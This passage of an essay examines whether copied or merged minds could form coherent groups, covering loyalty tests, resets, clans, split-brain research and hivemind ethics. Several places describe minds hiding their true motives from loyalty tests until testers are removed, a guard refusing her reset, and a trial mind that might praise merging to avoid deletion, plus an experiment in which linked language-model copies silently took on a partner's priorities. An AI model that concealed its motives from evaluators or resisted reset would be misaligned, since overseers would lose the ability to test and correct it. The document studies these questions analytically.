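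Behavioural tests can rule out common disloyalty more easily than rare disloyalty. If a thousand copies each face a different temptation and none gives in, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would give in to temptations of that sort. Shulman imagines operators copying a trusted state billions of times. If 3 in 1,000 gave in, a billion copies would include 3 million traitors. A million tests without a failure would lower the upper limit to about 3,000 in a billion.

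The failures would also tend to happen together. An argument that persuaded one guard would probably persuade every guard started from the same state, and an enemy who stole that state could rehearse arguments on it until one worked. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson says that uploads would fear the theft of their minds more than the death of any one copy. He also expects them to suspect that any unusual experience is a simulation designed to test their loyalty. This suspicion would keep them well behaved in strange situations, but it would make the tests harder to interpret, since a guard who refuses a bribe because she suspects a trap may not be loyal. She would reveal her real motives only when she was sure nobody was testing her, for instance after a coup had removed the testers.

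Even a perfect test applies only to a copy as she was when the operator saved her. In the earlier example, three copies of A spent a year in different jobs and came back with views that made their council contradict itself. Shulman proposes that members agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, so that fresh copies replace them before their values change. (Whether this agreement counts as consent when the operator chose who would make it is a separate question.) Nightly resets would have kept the three copies of A in agreement, but would also have prevented the council from learning what two of them found out about the neighbour and about deterrence.

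### Why willing lineages might spread

If renting the hardware for an upload costs less than the upload can earn, people will make more copies. Competition among the copies will then push wages down and rents up until the two are equal. In a perfectly competitive market, every upload would earn just enough to keep running. A lineage that got slightly more work out of the same hardware could outbid the others, which could then no longer afford to keep running.

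The size of the advantage needed for this depends on how close wages are to the cost of staying alive. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Book review* of *The Age of Em* asks whether Hanson means that wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. In a reply under the review, a commenter who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10 per cent would be typical. At that margin, independent uploads could not pay for their hardware if the price of their work fell by more than about 9 per cent. A rival with half their costs could easily cause such a fall.

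The same process would work even if most people refused to be deleted, because an operator needs only one excellent worker who doesn't mind, and can make as many copies of her as there is work for. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, so a rare temperament could quickly become the usual one. Alexander writes that anyone who doesn't want to take part gets left behind. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his similar worry that artificial minds might live much like slaves and that selection might have made them like it.

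Shulman adds that superorganisms would find it easier to profit from their discoveries. If an improved lineage copied itself without limit, its wages would fall to subsistence and nobody would recover the cost of the trials. Patents might help, but businesses would spend far more on upload labour than they now spend on any software, so they would be hugely tempted to pirate uploads. Members who shared the superorganism's aims would limit their own numbers without a court forcing them to.

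A government could forbid these practices. Shulman replies that an economy of uploads might double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed them could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then repeal their bans, or the leading country would impose its values on them. Enforcing a ban might itself require upload police whose values did not change.

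Shulman illustrates the military advantage with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, attacking would be a disaster for them. For a superorganism, Shulman says, the same loss would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war.

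The example does show that threats to kill a superorganism's members would not deter it. But war also destroys hardware, which stays free for the next copy when a translator is deleted after finishing a page. Hanson makes this distinction in *The Age of Em*, where uploads have little fear of death but do fear the destruction of war.

An economy would need a little over three doublings to grow back to ten times its size. If it doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, the attacker would need more than three months to recover, and by then any power that had stayed out of the war would have grown tenfold. It is also unclear what spoils a completely destroyed enemy would leave. The attack might make sense if there were only two powers, but with several it would mostly benefit the neutral ones.

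Shulman's argument from competition has another difficulty, which he raises himself in a different context. When falling slightly behind means extinction, lineages will be under pressure to adopt any alteration that raises output, even one that risks insanity or a change of values. He presents this as a danger to humanity, since the survivors might care about nothing that we value, and as a reason for superorganisms to form a singleton that could stop the race. But it also endangers the superorganisms, because one that refused every risky alteration might lose to one that took the risk and succeeded. Competition would therefore favour devoted members while making it harder to keep them devoted to the same things.

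### What holds the copies together

Identical psychology is not enough for coherence. Suppose two copies of Ada are running on a computer that will have room for only one of them after midnight. Both would say "I want to survive", but "I" refers to a different person in each case, so they are opponents. A thousand copies of a selfish person would likewise be rivals, and each could guess the others' tricks.

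A reader made much the same point in a comment on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias. Uploads gain little by agreeing if they all hold that the individual is paramount, or if they are all psychopaths. They must share a willingness to put the superorganism's needs, as stated by a particular chain of command, above their own lives. They could then differ about everything else and would not need to be copies of the same person.

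Shulman describes two attitudes that would make someone accept deletion. One is devotion to an aim. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The other is the belief that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Parfit's view of survival encourages this belief.

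Shulman's evidence for the second attitude is a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers thought a person would survive teletransportation and slightly fewer thought the person would die. In the 2020 survey, more thought the person would die than survive. Shulman concedes that the question was about a traveller and her successor. A superorganism requires members to care about copies who branched off from the same ancestor and now live separate lives, which is a less common attitude.

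The two attitudes would hold a group together in different circumstances. A woman who thinks of deletion as forgetting may agree to lose an hour or even a week, but she has much more reason to object to losing thirty years. Her belief also gives her no reason to do the group's work before she is deleted, and no comfort in a war that might destroy the saved states too.

Devotion covers these cases but creates another problem. Suppose a devoted guard discovers that her commander is a traitor an hour before her reset is due. The best thing she can do for the group is to refuse the reset and tell somebody. A superorganism therefore needs either members who obey even when they believe that obeying will harm the cause, or a way to listen to a copy before deleting her.

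Shulman argues that even selfish founders would create unselfish copies. Suppose A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both. B will be able to give up one day of running time so that C gains ten. A wants B to do this, but B may not want to once she exists. A therefore has a reason to train or alter herself before copying, so that B and C will care about each other as much as about themselves. The argument holds only if A has a method that works and does care equally about B and C. It also covers only sacrifices among A's own descendants, not sacrifices for anyone else's.

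Alexander points out that an employer might not need loyalty at all. Stimulating the brain's reward centres would be easy in software, and an employer who controlled a worker's reward centres could make her want only to do the task. Hanson thinks slavery would be rare among uploads because wages near subsistence leave an owner little profit, but low profit seems a better reason not to buy slaves than not to control employees. Such a workforce might be extremely coherent, but its aims would be those of whoever controlled the reward centres, and it would be more like a tool than a group agent. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a related claim in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, that biological humans will stay in charge of politics and business as long as artificial minds are robot-like in their psychology.

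Even completely devoted members of a group can disagree. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who call ant colonies "superorganisms". They say that no worker ant carries a plan of the colony in its head, and that the colony's order comes from its members' separate programmed responses. Uploads, unlike ants, would understand what their group was trying to achieve, and could therefore disagree about how to achieve it. For example, two copies who would both die to protect the same city may disagree about whether a neighbour is rearming.

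### Hanson's reply

In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson separates two arguments in Shulman's paper. The general argument is that evolution favours large groups with shared values, because coordination is very valuable and values are easy to share. The specific argument is that uploads could share values unusually easily.

Hanson disputes the general argument. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that an engineer could install in every part of a large system, when they may be mixed up with everything else the mind has learned. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the changes could take substantial resources. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, and people often coordinate without them.

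Hanson sees the same pattern in biology and human organisations. Values are more unified within one brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. If uploads made it somewhat easier to share values, he would expect groups somewhat larger than today's, not one group covering a whole civilisation.

Research on kinship gives him some support. In *Robin Hanson on Clans*, Kling (2013) quotes Hanson's earlier remark that people in most farming societies relied on their clans for production, war, law and insurance, and felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly. In *Kinship Systems, Cooperation and the Evolution of Culture*, Enke (2017) measured how tight kinship historically was in different societies, and found that those with loose ancestral ties cooperate and trust broadly. So strong loyalty within a group may reduce cooperation with outsiders.

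But human relatives become more distant with every generation, while a billion copies started from one saved state would all be equally closely related. The evidence therefore counts more against a superorganism that unites many lineages than against one made up of a single enormous lineage.

Hanson's objection to the specific argument is that one template would adapt badly to many tasks. Suppose a lineage does three jobs. A generalist scores 80 at each, while a specialist scores 100 at her own job and 60 at the other two. The generalist has the better average, 80 against 73, so she would make the better single template. But three kinds of specialist, each doing her own job, would produce 25 per cent more than copies of the generalist.

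Shulman could answer that a superorganism may keep a separate saved state for each occupation and test each one, so the amount of testing grows with the number of occupations rather than the number of copies. This is a reasonable answer, but each specialist needs years of separate training during which her values can change, and Hanson sees no easy way to merge everything the specialists learn into one mind.

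Resets make this problem worse, though by how much depends on the job. Suppose each month a guard runs without a reset makes her 1 per cent more productive, but also adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that, in any given month, she lets in an intruder who destroys a thousand months of work. Each month of running then adds a tenth of a month's work in expected losses, ten times the gain in productivity, so the group should reset her often. A researcher with the same added risk might improve by 2 per cent a month and be able to destroy only ten months of work. Her expected loss is a twentieth of the gain, so resetting her would be wasteful.

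These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that resets suit guards better than they suit researchers or ministers, who have to learn from events. A superorganism might therefore end up with unchanging guards whose leaders change over time.

Hanson also doubts that copies could be made extremely loyal without losing something else, perhaps mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already had a long time to adapt human minds to loyal teams. This is the weakest part of his reply. The members of human teams have always had children who compete with one another, and this alone could explain why evolution stopped short of total devotion. Copies who don't reproduce independently have no such conflict of interest, much like the cells of a body. Mass trials might turn up copies who are both devoted and quick-witted.

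Hanson's argument that most of Shulman's gains don't require devotion is much stronger. Under ordinary rules of property and trade, farmers have long faced starvation when their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced less efficient ones. Uploads could go further by agreeing to the terms of a copy's life before making it, for example that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to continue. The copy would remember having agreed. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thinks it would take much less selection than devotion would. Uploads would need property law anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of the same person would cost little extra.

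This weakens Shulman's argument from the market. If independent uploads will make short-lived copies under contract, they also save a factor of two or three, so a superorganism can no longer use that saving to outbid them. It might still have an advantage in mass trials, because fewer people would sign a contract that would probably make them mentally ill.

But a contract needs someone to enforce it. A copy who agreed in the morning to end at six may change her mind shortly before then, and a court that can enforce her contract has no power over a conspiracy or a war between sovereign states. Shulman gave political action as an example of coordination where legal methods are unavailable, and Hanson's reply does not address it. Contracts might therefore work nearly as well as devotion in business, but much less well in politics and war.

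### Clans in place of superorganisms

Hanson forecasts that copies will organise themselves into clans, which are lineages with their own institutions. Each of the thousand or so leading clans would go by a single name, such as John. Members would trust their clan more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin, but they would work in teams with copies of other people rather than as a single group. Hanson expects most of them to feel secure enough about their clan to focus on their team and their job. Clans would also keep members from meeting directly, to give them fewer chances to quarrel or compete.

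A clan raises and invests money, bargains over wages, and buys goods for its members. It may also own part of the firms that employ them, which gives the clan and those firms more reason to trust each other. It pays for young members to do impressive things that older copies can boast about, and it uses the records of millions of similar copies to advise members on their lives. The law holds the clan liable for what its members do, so it regulates their behaviour to protect its reputation.

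Hanson also expects clans to act as political units, with shifting coalitions of them dominating firms and cities. This would use up a lot of resources in lobbying and changes of policy. Favouritism towards copies of oneself would be a worse problem than favouritism towards relatives is now, and could make expert advice unreliable. In *Rules*, his chapter on law, he adds that courts may need more protection from coalitions, because clans may be better than families at forming them.

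Everyone in a clan has the same basic personality, so people who were good at governing people like themselves would do well. A clan might also commit to following decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen under each available policy. Hanson's book is very long but covers these suggestions only briefly, and Bayesian Investor Blog's review complains that he gives democracy less than twice as much space as swearing.

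Hanson's clans are closer to Shulman's superorganisms than his criticism suggests. Clan members go through simulations that test their loyalty. Colleagues may revert a depressed or lovesick upload to a version from before the trouble began. At any time, most uploads are spurs, who will end or retire to a much slower speed within hours. But a clan doesn't need its members to be devoted to a cause. A spur faces the question "Do I want to remember this?" and can answer it without reference to one.

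In a remark quoted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that uploads would be more loyal to their clans than farmers were to theirs. He apparently also wrote an unsigned reply in another discussion there, predicting that copies would be more altruistic towards one another, but perhaps not "far more" in the median clan. The median may not matter, however, because Shulman's argument requires only a few unusually devoted lineages, provided that devotion helps them to grow.

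Copies might also have a reason to stay alike that involves no deletion. In *Help Me Imagine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes copied groups who choose to organise their work the same way, watch the same films and eat the same dinners, so that each group's experience is useful to the others. But he notes that you learn almost nothing from an exact copy who does what you do, so these groups would want to stay a little different. This would slow the drift in their values but not stop it.

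Making clans liable for their members' crimes could push them towards Shulman's model. Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) reviews a book about societies governed by clans and finds its explanation convincing on why places without effective courts or police hold kin groups responsible for their members, and why this rules out some individual rights. Hanson's uploads do have courts, but a clan that pays for every member's crimes still has a strong reason to watch and test its members, and to reset any who seem likely to commit crimes.

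Chinese history shows that clan solidarity can both protect members and expose them to harm. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* compares counties by clan strength, using evidence such as ancestral halls and genealogical records. When the state made farmers surrender their animals for little compensation in 1955–56, areas with strong clans lost much less livestock. But in the famine of 1959–61, more people died where clans were stronger. The study's explanation is that elites also used kinship to control people. A clan of copies would have fewer internal differences for an elite to exploit, but somebody would still decide which saved state counted as the right one.

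### What trials with copies could settle

Short-lived copies and loyalty tests would probably be practical if uploads existed, since Shulman's main critic builds his own forecast on both. It is much less certain that devoted lineages would displace everyone else. That disagreement is partly about quantities nobody can yet measure. Neither identical twins nor historical clans are a good substitute for copies, because twins share genes but not memories, and clan members shared even less.

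With real uploads, an operator could start a thousand copies from one tested state, give them different jobs, and repeat the tests every month. If the copies stayed loyal for years, a superorganism could skip most resets and keep learning. If their loyalty faded within weeks, it would have to choose between keeping what they had learned and resetting them to stay unified. Mass training trials would also show whether the most devoted copies were worse at solving unfamiliar problems, as Hanson's point about mental agility implies.

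Employers of spurs would soon find out how many refuse to stop when their time is up. If almost none refused, contracts would be enough for ordinary business, and Hanson would be right about the market. If many refused, firms would pay extra for lineages whose copies reliably stopped, and the selection Shulman describes would begin.

The important political question is what copies do when no court can reach them. An operator could test this by privately offering each of a hundred copies a reward for betraying the other ninety-nine, with each copy sure that nobody would find out. If nearly all copies of ordinary people refused, groups of copies could stay united without being specially selected for devotion. If only the copies of a few unusual people refused, the outcome would depend on whether those people were also good enough at their jobs for anyone to copy them in large numbers.

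## Several minds merged into one

Copies of one person can still betray one another, because each has her own life to protect. Merging would remove that motive by leaving only one mind. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine two men, Albert and Bob, whose brains are connected as closely as the parts of a single brain. Eventually both men could consciously recall anything that either could. The result might be one mind, which Sotala and Valpola call Albob.

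Minds might want to merge to combine their knowledge. An economist who merged with a physicist could spot a connection between their fields that neither would have thought to mention to the other. Minds might also merge because they don't trust each other to keep an agreement. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge with one devoted to Sweden's, and the new mind would pursue both. Neither of the original minds could break the agreement later, because they would no longer exist separately.

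In an earlier mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009), Sotala argued that competition would favour merging. Brains process information well partly because their regions share large amounts of it quickly, and uploads who linked themselves in the same way might outcompete those who stayed separate. Copies of one person would find this easiest, because they have the most reason to trust one another and a method that joined two of them should work for the rest.

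### Three ways to join two minds

The first way is to wire two biological brains together. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola think that merging two people would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. For comparison, they cite an implant that let a paralysed person move a robotic hand by thought with only 96 electrodes.

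The second way uses an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Albert and Bob would each learn to use one, and engineers would then connect the two devices. The proposal assumes that all parts of the cortex work in much the same way, so engineers would need to copy only one basic design. Some evidence supports this assumption. When surgeons rerouted visual nerve fibres in young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area began to represent what the animals saw.

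The proposal also relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex favours the interpretation of its input that gets the most support from other areas, so the areas tend to settle on the same object. An exocortex that gave and received this kind of support would tend to settle on that object too, and the person would feel nothing unusual.

The third way is to upload both men first. If Albert and Bob ran on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no harder than connecting two of Albert's. This would remove the need for surgery, but signals from Bob's brain would still mean nothing to Albert's until it had learned what they predicted. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need months or even years to grow together with an exocortex. Uploads running at a hundred times human speed could complete a year of learning in under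 four days.

### What split brains show

The main evidence that connections could unite two minds comes from people whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes showing "hot" to such a patient's right hemisphere and "dog" to the left, which controls speech. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire. Neither hemisphere combines the words into "hot dog". Sotala and Valpola picture merging minds as the reverse of this surgery.

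Bekir and colleagues also found that unity may need far fewer fibres than the corpus callosum contains. They tested three patients with complete cuts and one whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. One of the three could locate a touch using the same hand in all 26 trials, but could point to the matching place on her other hand in only 4 of 30. The man with the remaining centimetre made no mistakes on either task and showed no sign of disconnection on any other test. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that the researchers do not yet know whether there is a critical number of fibres.

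This makes the engineering target smaller, but perhaps not by enough to help Albert and Bob. Even a tenth of the corpus callosum is more than 20 million fibres. The patient's two hemispheres had also worked together for 22 years before the operation, and had another six years to reorganise before the tests. Two strangers' brains would have no such history and no shared body to help them coordinate.

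Researchers also disagree about whether the operation creates two minds. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that a split-brain patient no longer combined information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately, and concludes that the conscious mind stays whole. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity in their three patients, and suspect that apparent unity in earlier studies came from one hemisphere picking up cues from the other's behaviour. If the operation doesn't reliably divide a mind, connecting two brains might not reliably merge their minds.

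### What brain interfaces could do by 2026

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. More than thirty people had already taken part in the company's studies. According to company figures summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), one user sent more than 10 bits a second, slightly better than most people manage with a mouse, and others typed up to 40 words a minute. These signals all travel out of the brain, but merging minds would also require detailed signals to travel in.

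Neuralink received a patent the same month that describes another approach. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would stimulate them. This might one day allow many more connections than wires do, but a patent does not show that a device works.

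Links from one human brain to another are much cruder. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a 2019 experiment in which two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read each person's decision, in effect a yes or a no, from electrodes on the scalp. It then passed the decisions to a third person, who could not see the game, by magnetically stimulating the back of her head.

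Lyreskog and colleagues classify such systems by how directly signals reach the brain and by how many participants both send and receive them:

| Kind | Signals | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | Indirect, such as text | Few links, in few directions | A group chat |
| NetMind | Indirect | Many, in all directions | Software that pools thousands of opinions into one decision |
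| UniMind | Direct to the brain | Few | BrainNet |
| MacroMind | Direct to the brain | Many, in all directions | None yet |

UniMinds and MacroMinds are weak when separate people collaborate and strong when a new joint entity appears. Albob would be a strong UniMind, and a merged parliament would be a strong MacroMind.

According to Lyreskog and colleagues, the usual theories of joint action don't fit these systems, because those theories require each participant to intend to act with the others. In one experiment, three monkeys with linked brain implants steered a marker that none could have steered alone, though none knew the others existed. Members of a large NetMind might likewise reach a decision that no member can explain or recognise as her own. This would be a serious defect in a government that had to justify itself to voters.

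### Hidden disagreement, secrets and sabotage

People who agree on a goal may discover after merging that they meant different things by it. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, study it further, and find that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. One of them might instead stop believing in communism. Merging could also create desires that neither mind had before and nobody could have predicted.

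Privacy is a barrier to merging even for people with nothing embarrassing to hide. If Bob is a doctor, merging would give Albert access to everything Bob's patients have told him, and Bob can't consent to that on his patients' behalf. A defence minister would have the same problem with military secrets. An enemy who captured any member of a merged group and could read that mind would learn everything the group knew.

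A rival could even build a mind to ruin the group it joined. The mind might have the wrong aims, believe false information, or contain a fault that disrupts the merger. It would not have to know about its flaw, so even honest answers might not expose it. The group could test each applicant by merging a copy of it with an isolated copy of the group. But like the loyalty tests for guards, this would catch common and immediate faults more easily than rare or delayed ones.

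### Whether merging ends the conflict

Merging would resolve some disagreements that voting can't. If the three members of the council that contradicted itself over defence spending merged, one mind would have all their evidence about the neighbour and deterrence. It could form a single view of each question and work out how much to spend.

Conflicting aims are harder, because by Harsanyi's theorem somebody still has to decide how much weight each member's goals get. In a council of separate minds, members can read the weights in a charter and object to them. In a merged mind, the weights might depend on the number and strength of the connections running each way. An engineer adjusting those connections could then settle the political question of whose goals count for more, and the merged mind might never notice.

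An experiment on language models illustrates how this could happen. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a small model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability, and let one copy read the other's internal memory while answering questions. The receiving copy always picked up a fact that only its partner had known. But when asked which priority it had been given at the start, it named its partner's in about 49 per cent of its answers, which it never did when it couldn't read its partner's memory.

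Doubling the strength of the link raised this figure to 96 per cent in one of the two models Xu tested and 85 per cent in the other. When the copies swapped priorities, the priority that had won before still tended to win, so its content mattered more than which copy held it. The receiving copy couldn't detect the intrusion. It reported a foreign memory about as often when Xu had inserted a copy of its own memory as when he had inserted a foreign one.

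Brains store memories very differently from language models, so emulated brains might not make the same mistake. Placing the foreign memory before the receiver's own, rather than over it, cut the confusion to 5 per cent in one model but only to 43 per cent in the other. Still, the experiment shows that a link can pass on knowledge perfectly without preserving whose aims are whose. A government formed through such a link would look harmonious from outside, and its members would sincerely report that they agreed.

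Coherence also depends on how many streams of thought the merged mind has. Sotala and Valpola expect directly connected brains to have only one, so a cabinet of twenty who merged this way could think about only one problem at a time. Sotala and Valpola suggest that an exocortex could support several streams with a shared memory, which would let the cabinet work on twenty problems at once. But the streams could draw different conclusions from the same memories, and the cabinet would again need a way to settle disputes.

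### Who Albob is

Albob would remember both Albert's wedding and Bob's. If psychological continuity preserves a person, both men seem to have survived, but two different men can't both be identical to Albob. Branching raises the same problem in reverse, because one person then has two successors.

Sotala and Valpola describe two responses. Some versions of the psychological view accept that Albob is both men. Others say that continuity preserves identity only when it links one earlier person to one later person, which may imply that Albob is someone new and that Albert and Bob no longer exist. Asking Albob wouldn't settle the question, because he would feel like both men either way.

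If, as Parfit argues, continuity matters more than identity, the important question is how much of Albert continues. His memories may survive the merger better than his ability to act on his plans. Albob can remember both childhoods, but he can't spend every evening at the piano, as Albert planned, and also spend every evening sailing, as Bob planned. In a merger of a thousand people, all of Albert's memories might survive while his wishes had almost no effect on what the merged mind did.

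### What Albob owes

Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind would be bound by contracts that its members had signed, but don't answer. Debt is the easiest case. Suppose Albert, who owes a bank £50,000, merges with Bob, who has £80,000 in savings, to form Albob. If Albob were a new person who owed nothing, any debtor could escape his creditors by merging. When two companies merge, the resulting company normally takes over the debts of both. The same rule would suit Albob, since Bob could look at Albert's accounts before agreeing to merge.

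Promises about conduct are harder to combine. If Albert promised one group of voters that he would oppose a treaty, and Bob promised another group that he would sign it, Albob has to break one of those promises. Bob would also break his promise of confidentiality to his patients by merging.

Crime is harder still. If Albert had committed fraud, imprisoning Albob would punish Bob for something he didn't do, while releasing Albob would let Albert escape punishment. The law could reduce these problems by making people settle criminal charges and conflicting promises before merging, but it couldn't do much about crimes discovered afterwards.

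Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether two people who merge, do something wrong and then disconnect are responsible as a group, as individuals, or not at all, because the agent that acted no longer exists. They suggest that the answer could depend on whether the merger is reversible. If it isn't, the merged mind has to answer for itself as one large individual. If it is, the former members may be accountable for whatever they intended or could have foreseen.

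This seems right for debts. If Albob could borrow a million pounds and then split into one man with the money and another with the debt, nobody would lend to him. But uploads make it less clear what counts as taking a mind apart. An operator could delete Albob and restart Albert from a state saved before the merger. This Albert would remember nothing that Albob did and would have taken no part in it. At most, he could be held responsible for agreeing to merge if he could have foreseen the harm.

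### The case for a hivemind

So far merging has looked like a risky way to gain knowledge and trust. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2021) argues that it might also be a good way to live. Danaher and Petersen classify groups by their degree of rational unity (unity of reasoning) and phenomenological unity (unity of experience). Albob would have a great deal of both.

They first ask readers to keep an open mind. Moral opinion has changed enormously, on slavery for instance, so present opinion may be wrong too. The belief that individuals matter most is fairly recent and is stronger in the West than elsewhere. People already use their phones to share what they see and to coordinate with others, and each improvement in the technology could extend this sharing and coordination a little further.

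Danaher and Petersen then give four reasons why a hivemind might be desirable:

- **Intimacy.** Friends and lovers try to overcome the barriers between them, and shared experience would remove those barriers. If intimacy requires two people, a partial merger could preserve some separateness.
- **Achievement.** Hard problems increasingly need large teams, and a more unified group could solve more of them. It matters far more that somebody cures cancer than who does it.
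- **Impartiality.** Much selfishness comes from treating the boundary between oneself and others as very important. Members of a hivemind would no longer see that boundary.
- **Meaning.** Most theories of a meaningful life don't require a separate self. On some of them, joining something larger adds meaning, and a hivemind might also outlive any individual.

For a government, the strongest argument for merging is the one from achievement, although it holds only if ordinary cooperation would do worse. The argument from impartiality works only if everyone joins. Twelve ministers who merged might become perfectly fair to one another yet care no more than before about the millions they governed. Lyreskog and colleagues likewise note that a collective mind could itself be partial. The arguments from intimacy and meaning give individuals reasons to merge, but they don't show why anyone should want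 a merged ruler.

Danaher and Petersen also reply to three objections, about individualism, history and consent. The historical objection is that communist and nationalist regimes sacrificed individuals to the group, with terrible results. They answer that those regimes did not try to create a single mind, relied on coercion, and lacked the technology to overcome people's separateness. The point about coercion is good, but the one about technology is less reassuring, because a society on its way to full unity would still contain people who could suffer separately, and leaders who could tell them that the whole mattered more.

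### Whether one body makes one agent

The objection about individualism draws on Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit. Korsgaard accepts that there may be no deep fact that makes someone a single person. She argues that people have to be single agents anyway, because they have to act and each has only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to your limbs, you would get nothing done until they agreed.

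The second part of her argument is about what it is like to decide. When you choose between two desires, you think of yourself as someone who can weigh reasons for acting on either, rather than just waiting to see which is stronger. This requires a single point of view. Careers, friendships and other long projects extend that point of view into the future, because pursuing them requires you to remain the same agent.

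Medical cases show that having one body makes agreement necessary but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Hemispheric disparity theory*, some patients with disconnected hemispheres dress and undress repeatedly, or stand still although they intend to walk. *Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient whose hands completed a task together. His left hand then began to undo it with the right hand's help, and afterwards the original action started again. A merged government could likewise pass a law and repeal it soon after, with everyone cooperating both times.

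Korsgaard says that her argument depends on technology. She holds that the human body is the basic unit of action "as things stand", and she already counts states and other organised groups as agents. Danaher and Petersen rely on this concession. They add that people already build cultures whose results no individual plans, and that a merged mind could be seen as one larger individual. They also note that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, have little sense of a self that lasts through time. The Strawson example is weak because he still has to decide, at any given moment, what his one body will do.

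Uploading removes the constraint that Korsgaard started from, because Albob could control two robots, or none. His Albert half could sign a treaty in Geneva while his Bob half denounced it in New York, and nothing physical would force them to agree. But shared resources might impose a different constraint. Korsgaard says that people who live on the same territory urgently need to form a state, and uploads who shared one treasury or one army would similarly need a common decision about how to use it. Other governments could add to the pressure by refusing to recognise more than one signature. A merged mind might therefore be most unified in decisions about things its members couldn't split between them.

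### Consenting to merge

One objection is that nobody can validly consent to stop being a separate person, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that a slave loses freedom but keeps a sense of self, whereas members of a partial hivemind could keep both, including the freedom to withdraw. Full merging would be more like euthanasia, because the separate self would end. If people can rationally consent to death for the sake of something they value more, they can also consent to merging, which might be easier to justify because parts of the person would continue.

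But the survival of those parts can also make merging harder to consent to. Albob would have Albert's memories and skills, and might use them for purposes Albert hated. Nobody can use a person's mind this way after euthanasia. A patient who chooses death knows roughly what he is choosing, whereas Albert would be agreeing to whatever Albob came to want. Albert also can't consent for people who depend on him. If he held elected office, merging would give his powers to someone his voters had never considered.

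Economic pressure to merge is another problem. Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should force people into a hivemind, but even without force, people might have to merge to make a living if merged minds earned much more. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging for this reason. They also expect competition to favour minds that don't care about preserving their identity. After enough of this selection, almost everyone might sincerely consent to merging, because the lineages that would have refused had died out.

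Danaher and Petersen sensibly advise people to try moderate degrees of merging before they do anything irreversible, but a moderate trial could mislead. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the unity of the two hemispheres may depend on a threshold, so that gradual changes have no visible effect until a critical point. A weak link between Albert and Bob might seem harmless for the same reason. Each step could also change the person who decides on the next one, so that although Albert alone would agree to the first link, the mind that agreed to the last might already be mostly Albob. Sotala and Valpola also do not know whether merged minds could separate again, or whether there is a point after which separation would do serious damage.

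Uploads could run a better trial. Copies of Albert and Bob could merge and live as Albob for a year while the originals stayed as they were. The originals could then question Albob and decide whether to merge before merging had altered their judgement. But the trial would create someone with interests of his own. Albob might not want to be deleted if Albert and Bob decided against merging, so he might praise merging to stay alive.

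Keeping the original Albert would also remove one of the main reasons to merge. Bob could trust a merger because it left no separate Albert to betray him. A saved copy of Albert would have its own interests and could return to pursue them, perhaps against Bob. The more easily Albert could change his mind, the less Bob could rely on his agreement to merge.

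## Leaving a group that owns everything

A member of a collective who hasn't merged with it can, in principle, leave, but how much this protects her depends on what she can take with her. The Hutterites, a Christian group dating from the sixteenth century, have long experience of this problem, because the members of their farming colonies in Canada and the United States own nothing individually. Their church's constitution requires members to give the colony all their time, work and earnings in return for support for themselves and their families. Anyone who leaves or is expelled gets no share of the colony's property. Disputes over these rules reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1970 and 1992.

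### The two Hofer cases

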